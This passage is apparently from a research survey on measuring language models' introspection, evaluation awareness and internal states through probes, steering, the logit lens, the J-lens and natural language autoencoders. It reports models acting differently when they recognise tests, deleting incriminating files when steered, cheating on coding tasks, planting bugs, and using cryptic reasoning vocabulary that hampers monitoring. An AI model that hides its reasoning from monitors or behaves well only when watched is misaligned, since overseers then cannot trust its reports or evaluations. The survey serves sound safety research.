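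Lindsey requires the model's answer to be correct, to depend on the injected state, and not to be inferred from the model's own output. A model steered towards bread might report the injection only after noticing that it had been writing about bread. The best examples are therefore those where the model reports an injection before its text could have revealed it. In one, Lindsey injected the direction for text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and connected it with loudness or shouting.

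The two best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the most suitable layer and strength. False positives are rare in related experiments. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on large Qwen and Llama models and found no false positives in 30 and 50 trials without an injection. With so few trials, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also reports a false-positive rate of 0%.

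Steering may simply make a model more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this on small open models by also asking questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. It concludes that a general shift towards "yes" makes the detection question unreliable in these models. In the larger Qwen model, Lederman and Mahowald found little bias on simple questions but more on strange ones. At one setting, the steered model claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time.

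The models also often fail to identify what they have supposedly detected. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is. If the same is true of emotions, a model might correctly report that something is unusual and then call it "frustration" only because that word fits the conversation.

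On the favourable reading, noticing something unusual is already a limited form of introspection. At the settings where Lederman and Mahowald found the effect most convincing, Qwen reported injections more often than it answered "yes" to any of the strange questions. Even when the models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than in trials without one. Later layers then suppressed this signal.

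A model's reports also depend on its training. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest in models trained to act as assistants. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report injected concepts, including one it had never seen in training. Training can probably also discourage such reports.

When a model is asked whether an injection has occurred, a "no" is much weaker evidence than a "yes". Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model reports 20% of them with no false alarms. An injection is then certain after a "yes", but still 44% likely after a "no". These figures come from favourable laboratory conditions, so it seems reasonable that Claude admitted in benvanik's log analysis that it couldn't tell how deeply it was thinking.

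Researchers could test emotional self-reports directly by combining Anthropic's two methods. They would add the "desperate" direction at the strength that led to cheating in every run, then ask the model, before it wrote any code, whether it noticed anything. They would compare its answers with those from unsteered runs and from runs with a random direction of the same strength. If the model reported desperation mainly when the "desperate" direction was present, its answers would contain information missing from the calm transcripts of the coding task.

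## Remarks about being tested

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to delete evidence of a link between the vendors it recommended and payments it received. It refused and wrote that the scenario "appears to be testing whether I will" delete the files. That remark makes the refusal less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it otherwise would.

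Evaluators count a model's remarks about being tested to judge how far they can trust a test's results. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had often remarked on being tested. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic adds that it expects the model was aware of the test even when it didn't say so.

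A model's awareness of being tested is spoken if the model remarks on the test in its text. It is unspoken if the model doesn't mention the test but its activations or behavior differ between the test and ordinary use.

The test awareness that a model states openly may not distort results much by itself. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* cites a study by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which 3–6% of runs contained a remark about being tested. Those runs refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the rest. Even at the top of both ranges, they would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point (0.06 × 18). Some of that increase could come from blatantly harmful requests, which may prompt both a remark and a refusal. The larger worry is how many of the other runs involved awareness that the model didn't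 mention.

### How evaluators count the remarks

A keyword search takes the least compute, but it works badly for coding agents, which routinely write "test" when discussing software tests. It also misses remarks phrased in other words, such as a guess that "the scoring may reward" declining a request. Most evaluators now have a second model read the transcript and flag remarks about being tested.

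The result then depends on what the second model counts as a remark. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate responses from six open models to prompts from MASK, a test of honesty. A score of 0 means no awareness, 1 weak or ambiguous signs, 2 an explicit statement and 3 a change of strategy because of the test. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 scored above 0 in 6.1% of 3,000 responses, more than any other model. Only four of those responses scored 2 or 3, so an evaluator could report about 180 aware responses or four, depending on the cutoff.

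Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 also conflict. According to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8*, one count showed more spoken awareness of being tested than in recent models and another showed less, and Anthropic seems confident that the second is wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the judge models are largely from the same family as the model they assess, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

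The system prompt can also change how often a model remarks that it is being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no such remarks from most of the open models it surveyed, and that removing instructions to reflect on one's own thinking eliminated them even in capable models. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested creates another problem because the question is itself a hint, as *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out.

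### From 2% to 20.6%

The best-known increase in remarks about being tested comes from a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The study compared early and late versions of a model from one stretch of the training of OpenAI's o3, when reinforcement learning targeted capabilities and safety training had not yet begun. The rate of these remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% in alignment tests, which check whether a model will lie, cheat or break rules.

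That figure is the share of responses with a remark such as "This looks like a test of alignment". A follow-up, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), adds that the training included no alignment tests. On difficult engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero throughout, so the model had not picked up a phrase that it used everywhere, as ChatGPT did with "goblin".

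The follow-up also counts a broader category it calls metagaming, in which the model reasons about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. This includes guesses about hidden tests or what earns a reward, even if the model never concludes it is being evaluated. Metagaming became more common on both alignment tests and engineering tasks.

Longer chains of thought probably don't explain the increase in such remarks, although they would leave more room for them. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

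The model may have become more ready to voice the thought, which is harder to rule out. During the same stretch of training, it didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when researchers showed it transcripts and asked. OpenAI suggests that the model's inclination changed, not its ability. That could mean the model more often considered whether it was being tested without being asked, which would raise *p* in the word-rate formula, or that it considered this as often as before but wrote it down more, which would raise *a*.

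One comparison shows that the remarks also depend on what the model stands to gain or lose. In one version of a question-answering task, a high score would block the model's deployment, and in the other, a low score would. Across many definitions of awareness, remarks increased significantly during training only in the first version. The model learned that it was being evaluated in both versions and had the same information about it, so a difference in recognition can't account for this, and the count partly reflects whether the test matters to the model's decision.

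The September study also tested whether the remarks affect behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed passages expressing awareness of being tested from chains of thought, and decreased when they inserted such passages from other transcripts (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). This is good evidence that the text influences what the model does next. But an inserted passage, like an appended "Wait", can't show what the model had recognised beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test whether the remarks are a reliable sign of recognition.

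The effect also varies widely between scenarios. In one, the model answers a survey and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. The model reasoned about oversight more and more during training, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no net change.

### Ordinary words in unusual senses

The chains of thought in the September study contained words that readers struggled to interpret. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often than in general web text. Some odd words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, and "fudge" and "cunning" seemed to be associated with breaking rules. But "illusions" and "overshadow" changed meaning from one use to another, and often appeared in cryptic phrases such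 as "disclaim illusions".

The researchers found unusual words by comparing how often words appear in the chains of thought and on the web. This identifies words that need explaining but does not show what they mean. For the follow-up, OpenAI classified uses of "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" by whether they referred to something inside or outside the scenario. The model seldom used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of the uses referred to outside oversight or feedback. OpenAI found the terms only through extensive manual review.

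As the model wrote more about reward, it also searched more often for a program that might be grading it, which is further evidence for a fairly literal reading of "reward".

The meaning of "Redwood" is less clear. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed METR's tests to Redwood Research, a different safety organisation. GPT-5 may have been wrong about who wrote the tests, or it may use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety. In the five scenarios OpenAI examined, its model used the word more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. This supports the second explanation but doesn't prove it. Researchers could test it more directly by replacing "Redwood" with "a safety test" in the chain of thought and checking whether the model continues in the same way.

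Such changes undermine any measure based on a fixed dictionary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "scoreboard" appears once per 10,000 words early in training and refers to outside oversight in one use out of five. Later it appears four times per 10,000 words and refers to outside oversight in four uses out of five. The count has quadrupled, but relevant uses have risen 16-fold, from 0.2 to 3.2 per 10,000 words. Nobody could make this correction for "illusions", because readers can't agree on which uses are relevant.

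Building the dictionary from the model's own text, as SELFDOUBT does, would only partly help. That method would find "scoreboard", but it sorts phrases by their similarity to seed words, and this similarity probably reflects how people normally use the phrases. The problem may grow. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes the model's reasoning as denser and containing more jargon than that of earlier models, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

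### Steering against awareness

Developers increasingly compare a model's remarks about being tested with its activations in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers identified directions in the model's activations associated with tests, fiction or suspicious content. They derived one from the difference between the activations for a sentence about an AI being tested and those for a sentence about an AI talking to a user. Steering the model away from each direction made such remarks rarer in the main test, which gave the model chances to misbehave.

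| Test | Sonnet 4.5: runs with a remark | Harmful actions | Harmful actions with steering | Claude Sonnet 4: harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances to misbehave (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Steering along ten random directions of the same kind reduced remarks about being tested less and led to no harmful actions, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the increase in harmful actions in the first test. In the second test, one or a few cases in 50 could be chance. Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on awareness of being tested, but even when steered, it behaved no worse than its predecessor in these tests. Anthropic adds that this needn't involve any strategy, since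 recognising a test might remind the model of its principles.

In one transcript, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When steered, it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal, but Anthropic also considers it possible that steering degraded the model's reasoning.

Without steering, the link was weak. In 1,000 runs of an earlier version, activity along four of these directions modestly separated responses that contained remarks from those that didn't. The activations came partly from the responses, so they could have encoded a remark that was already there. The separation was even weaker when the researchers used activations from the prompts alone.

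*Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on the model's system card, reports that steering during audits reduced the model's spoken awareness of being tested without much effect on its unspoken awareness. Cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts increased modestly. Someone who relied on the model's remarks would have overestimated how much awareness the steering had removed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model made remarks about being tested in about 6% of audit transcripts, a substantial increase, but that awareness had only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic also used three probes and asked the model to rate how likely each transcript was to be a test. Sonnet 5 was about as aware as Mythos 5 according to the probes, but less aware according to its own ratings.

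The two methods also gave different results on which tests looked real. The model's ratings could distinguish tests based on real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, but the probes couldn't. The ratings couldn't distinguish invented tasks in a real coding environment from real use. Both methods easily identified entirely simulated conversations. Anthropic notes that probes may pick up irrelevant concepts, and that a later rating may not reflect the model's state during the original run.

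### Said, represented, both or neither

*Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, gives the figures for a two-by-two table as shares of all turns in Anthropic's automated audits.

| | Activations suggest awareness | Activations don't |
|---|---|---|
| Text mentions a test | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Text doesn't mention a test | 6.5% | 83.0% |

The other 9.4% of turns were unclear. Among the rest, the activations suggest awareness in 7.5% of turns overall and 7.3% of turns without a remark, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from the absence of a remark. The figure is higher, about 27%, for turns with a remark, but only about one in 23 of the turns where the activations suggest awareness contains one.

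Nearly three quarters of the remarks come from turns where the activations didn't suggest awareness. Some may be stock phrases. Remarks were about 30% more common than in Opus 4.6, which the notes attribute mainly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model words them. Alternatively, the analysis of activations may miss many real cases. If every remark reflected awareness and the analysis missed the same share of cases in turns without remarks, the true figure would be roughly 24% rather than 6.5%. False alarms would make the true figure lower.

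The rate also depends heavily on whether turns or transcripts are counted. The activations suggest awareness in about 7% of turns but in 29% of transcripts, because a transcript counts if even one of its turns does. Sonnet 5's 6% is a share of transcripts, so it can't be compared with the 1.1% of Mythos Preview's turns that contain a remark.

Steering Mythos Preview away from awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when steered, it showed misaligned behaviour less often than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

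The two measures agree even less in open models. Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a user or an evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated test prompts from ordinary conversations fairly well (AUROC above 0.7). But the correlation between the probe's score and the judge's never exceeded 0.19, and in most models a random direction correlated with the judge's score just as well.

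This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it appears. All the prompts came from MASK, so the comparison included tests but no ordinary conversations, and at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. With so little variation, even two good measures could correlate weakly. Pushing OLMo's activations towards the evaluation side raised the average score by up to 0.7 in the smaller model and 0.2 in the larger, which shows some connection. However, the steering direction came from prompts that name an evaluator, so steering may have raised the score partly by making the model more likely to mention one.

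### What a falling count would mean

Suppose that a model is aware of being tested in 40% of runs and says so in half of those, so 20% of all runs contain a remark. After new training, 5% do. The drop could mean that awareness fell to 10% of runs and the model still mentions it half the time, or that awareness stayed at 40% and the model now mentions it in one case out of eight.

The model's behaviour could show whether training made it less aware of being tested or only less likely to mention it. If the model was aware in 40% of runs before the training, and misbehaves in 2% of aware runs and 12% of the others, its overall rate of misbehaviour was 8%. A drop in awareness to 10% of runs would raise that rate to 11%, while a drop in mentions alone would leave it at 8%. An evaluator would need about 1,500 runs of each version of the model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison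 works only if the training didn't change the model's behaviour in other ways.

The most striking decline in OpenAI's data doesn't meet that condition. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says that the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it may have learned not to put its metagaming into words. In the question-answering task, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period, so the model hadn't stopped writing about it altogether. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy might make awareness of being tested less visible instead of less common.

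A better test compares a model's behavior on two matched tasks, one that looks like an evaluation and one that looks like ordinary use. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to write more type hints, a kind of annotation in Python code, when a task looked like an evaluation. They then resampled the reasoning until their detector found no remarks about being tested. The difference in type hints remained, at 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one, though a count of remarks would have been zero in both. The result shows that models trained this way can behave differently on apparent evaluations even when the detector finds no such remarks, but it doesn't show how often this happens in other models.

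Probes can provide a second measurement, but the evaluator has to validate them again after each change in training. In OLMo 3, the probe's direction changed considerably between the base model and the first fine-tuned version, then hardly at all in later stages. But in the 32-billion-parameter version, the share of responses with a nonzero score rose from 3.8% to 6.1% in the last stage, which teaches the model to write a chain of thought. The extra text may have given it more room for remarks. Activity along a direction can change even if the direction doesn't, so the evaluator would also need to compare the probe's scores.

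It would help to count comments on other aspects of the scenario, such as an implausible date or an oddly worded email. If these became rarer at the same rate as remarks about being tested, the model would probably be commenting less in general.

To check other methods of detecting metagaming, OpenAI is using the remarks that models still make about being tested. This is a sensible use of an incomplete measure, but a method that works on transcripts with remarks may have learned to recognise the remarks themselves. The method also has to work on transcripts without remarks where the evaluator knows from the model's behaviour that it treated the test differently.

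## Words read from the activations

Searching a model's text for remarks misses anything the model doesn't write. Some researchers therefore decode words from the model's activations, which exist for every token, whatever the text says. They still have to decide what the decoded words are evidence of.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. To choose its next token, a model multiplies its last activation by a fixed matrix, W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix too early:

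1. Run the model on a text and save the activation h from a middle layer.
2. Skip the remaining layers and rescale h as the model would rescale its last activation.
3. Multiply the result by W to get a score for every token.
4. Convert the scores to probabilities and read the top words.

In symbols,

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling and softmax is the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities.

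In an invented example that leaves out the rescaling, a model with three words and two-number activations reads "The capital of France is". Its middle activation is (1, 2) and its last is (3, 1).

| Word | Row of W | Middle layer: score | Probability | Last layer: score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "city" | (0.5, 1.0) | 2.5 | 61% | 2.5 | 27% |
| "Paris" | (1.0, 0.5) | 2.0 | 37% | 3.5 | 73% |
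| "banana" | (−1.0, 0) | −1.0 | 2% | −3.0 | 0.1% |

The lens gives "city" as the model's best guess partway through its layers and "Paris" as its final guess. Real models behave similarly. After the text "GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's top guess was "oreceptor" in earlier layers and "oregressive" in later ones.

The logit lens works only if middle layers encode words roughly as the last layer does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible words for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens corrects for differences between layers by using a separate conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But a conversion trained that way can give the final answer too early and miss the steps that led to it.

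### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, derive the conversion from cause and effect instead. They measure how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ and position t would change the last layer's activations at that position and all later ones. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

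The reading is softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h)), which becomes the logit lens if J_ℓ leaves h unchanged. The averaging is meant to pick out words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later, in many contexts. The method is called the J-lens, after the Jacobian, the mathematical name for such a table of effects.

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually up to 25, with positive weights. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens's readings make sense from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Readings from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly predict the next token.

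When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it output only the answer, 49. The top J-lens reading was 21 at first, then 42, and 49 only in the last layers, which is the order the calculation requires.

The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which people become aware of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and the article *J-Space* concludes that the result doesn't demonstrate subjective experience or its absence.

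### Swapping decoded words

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the decoded words. They measured how much of an activation lay along each of two words' directions, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, but it answers 6 when "spider" is swapped for "ant".

| Intervention | Result |
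|---|---|
| Swap the unspoken middle step in 50 two-step questions | The predicted new answer comes first in 70% of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5 |
| Apply the same kind of swap to 16 different questions about countries, months, animals and numbers | The predicted answer comes first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Swap "Spanish" for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model names French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author, but still continues the passage in Spanish |
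| Remove the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide band of layers | Accuracy on two-step questions falls to nearly zero, while simple classification is almost unaffected |

The first two rows are better evidence than a simpler experiment in which the model thinks of a sport. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" makes the model name rugby, but the J-lens finds directions by their effect on output words, so some effect on the named word follows from the method itself. In the spider example, the swap inserted "ant" rather than the answer, "6". The direction for "ant" might contain some of the direction for "6", but this is unlikely because swapping the middle step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

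Gurnee and colleagues also located the unspoken middle steps without the J-lens and split each resulting direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part, with 10–15% of the variation, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. The outside part did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the inside part fixed. For questions of this kind, the part that can be put into words therefore accounts for most of the effect on the answer.

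### Processes outside the J-space

Other processes bypass the J-space entirely. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with a fixed line width, it starts new lines at about the right place, so it must track the number of characters. Yet no numbers appear in the J-lens readings during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties doesn't move the line break. If a user asks how long the line is, numbers appear in the readings, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65.

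The count determines what the model does next in both cases, so it is an internal state in the sense used here, but a word for it can be decoded in only one. Failing to decode a word for a state is therefore weak evidence that the state is absent. Gurnee and colleagues warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it, too, bypasses the J-space.

A state may also have no single word that describes it. The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) shows up as two separate words. It also doesn't show how the words relate to each other. A list with "user", "lie" and "suspect" could mean that the model suspects the user of lying or that it expects the user to suspect a lie. Some readings contain words that no one can interpret.

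### What "fake" stands for

A decoded word is a label from the vocabulary, and the person reading it may supply a meaning that the computation lacks. "Fake" appears in several of Gurnee and colleagues' case studies. They take it as recognition that a staged blackmail scenario is artificial, as a judgement about invented search results the model receives, and as a description of the model's own plan when Opus 4.6 can't find a bug and plants one. Each interpretation is reasonable, but it depends on knowing the rest of the transcript.

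"Damn" is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "Damn" appeared among the top five words in 82% of trials with the finished model and 30% with its base model. It never did when they asked the model to think about the thing instead. They tentatively suggest that the finished model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but acknowledge they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction, causes the word. Telling a model not to think about something may itself make "damn" more likely, just as asking for the simplest fix makes "simplest" more likely.

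Similar problems affect other ways of finding directions in the activations. Often a person or another model looks at the inputs where a direction is most active and names what those inputs have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that training doesn't make such directions interpretable, so researchers have to establish their meaning afterwards.

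Coincidences are also likely because there are so many readings. Suppose an analyst reads the top 25 words at 14 layers for each of 1,000 tokens, which gives 14,000 lists. If the lists were independent, a word that appears by chance in one list out of 10,000 would turn up at least once in about 75% of such transcripts. Neighbouring lists overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a single striking word is still weak evidence unless the analyst chose the word and the position beforehand.

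For one test, Gurnee and colleagues used a fixed list of words, including "fake", "trick" and "secretly". They counted how often these words were read from the model's activations at the start of answers to 40 ordinary coding requests. The words were almost absent in a normal model and common in one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The count rose with training that taught cheating and fell partway back after safety training, as a measure of a deceptive tendency should. However, it was already substantial in a version that had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet had any reinforcement learning on coding. Some of the count may therefore reflect the subject of those documents.

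### Descriptions in whole sentences

Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that receive another model's activations and a question about them, then answer in sentences. But the question can suggest its own answer. If an analyst asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may just guess "yes".

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the question by training two copies of the model together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

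‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

so a description earns a better reward the more it helps the second copy. The team reports success as the share of the activations' variation that the reconstruction explains. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The verbaliser wrote nonsense without preparation, so the team first fine-tuned both copies on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. This fine-tuning brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

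Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly. Most of the information therefore seems to be in their ordinary meaning, rather than in a private code between the two copies that only looks like English.

The accuracy tests use five settings in which the researchers know something that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested, but the gains were sometimes small. On one classification test, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. A language model that could read the whole text would also do well on these tests, so they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

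*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets up a stricter comparison. One test uses English essays by people with nine native languages. The researchers give the model Qwen3-8B either the essay or descriptions of the model's activations, then ask for the writer's native language, using 32 phrasings of the question. If the descriptions led to better answers than the essay did, they would contain something that the model doesn't state when asked directly.

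### Plausible additions

The descriptions often contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme passed, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

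The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones. These checks help with claims about the text, but there are no comparable known answers for checking claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

The reconstruction score can't be used as a measure of truth, because false descriptions can also score well. Researchers working with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B began the training with deliberately false summaries. Compared with ordinary training, the variation explained fell only from 70% to 68%, but the share of claims that a Claude model judged plausible fell from 7.6% to 0.7%. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough for much of the reconstruction.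 The descriptions for Qwen were far less accurate than those for Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over to larger models.

The verbaliser can also draw on its own memory. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that had learned to exploit biases that a fictional Oxford study attributed to reward models. The verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the study, which was not in the material used to train it as a verbaliser. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the model, so it had already learned about the study. The source of the information doesn't matter to an investigator who only wants a lead. To find out whether it came from the activation, the team could give the same verbaliser activations from a normal model and see whether it still named the study.

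Sentences read from the activations can also omit things. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was being tested, but the descriptions of the neighbouring tokens didn't mention this.

### Predictions and interventions

A description is more credible if it predicts something that its reader didn't already know. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions repeatedly described the user as really being a native speaker of that language, often well before the reply began. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found such examples in the data. Searching the model's English text for signs of Russian would have found little before it switched languages.

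This is the best case for decoding activations. The reading showed something not yet in the output, and later evidence that didn't depend on interpreting the words supported it. The planted bug in Opus 4.6 is a similar but less thoroughly checked case. There, "fake" appeared in the J-lens readings before the model had written any word related to deception.

Researchers can also edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description of its plan, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making related changes. They used the reconstructor to convert both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

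In a better test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit didn't add a number, so it can't have worked by promoting a word that then appeared in the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through the public API.

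Editing a description tests the reconstructor more directly than it tests the description. The reconstructor can turn any sentence into a direction, even one about something the model never represented, and that direction might still change the model's answer. A useful control would make the same edit to an invented description and compare the effects.

The J-lens swaps are better evidence about the reading itself, because they worked best when the original word was strongly present before the swap. Swapping "France" for "China" also changes the capital, language and continent that the model gives, so the direction behaves like the concept in several ways. Labels such as "damn" need comparable tests. For example, if removing "damn" made the model worse at some later correction, the label would have a function beyond its ordinary meaning.

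### Training that changes the readings

None of this shows that decoded words would remain informative if developers used them as a training signal. If a model plants bugs and its developer penalises the word "fake" in its J-lens readings during training, the model might stop planting bugs, or it might represent the same plan through other words or outside the J-space.

Training a model's output can change the words researchers decode from its activations. When Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma to answer more calmly, its middle layers favoured negative emotion words less. Gurnee and colleagues changed the readings more deliberately. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and fine-tuned it only on reflections that applied ethical principles. They didn't ask it to reflect in later tests. On one set, where an agent had planted a bug, its average dishonesty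 score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readings.

Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so most of the improvement depended on those words. On a second set, removing similar words reversed only part of the gain. But this training rewarded the text of the reflections, not the readings, so it doesn't test whether a model under pressure would learn to keep certain words out of its J-space.

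Training can also make an oracle worse at reading activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses models that have learned a secret word but avoid saying it. Further training on such models' activations can leave an oracle unable to report particular concepts, instead of making it better at reading those models. An analyst who then found no trace of a secret could easily conclude that it was absent from the activations, when the oracle had failed to report it. Regularly planting known concepts in the activations and checking whether the oracle reports them would reveal this failure.

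To test selection directly, an experimenter could train a model with a penalty on a fixed list of decoded words, then count planted bugs, which the penalty doesn't measure. They would have to recompute the J-lens after training, because the old directions might no longer fit, and then look for substitutes such as "staged" or "invented". Removing most of the J-space impairs multi-step reasoning, so hiding an entire plan might make the model somewhat less capable. Avoiding a handful of words would probably have a much smaller effect.
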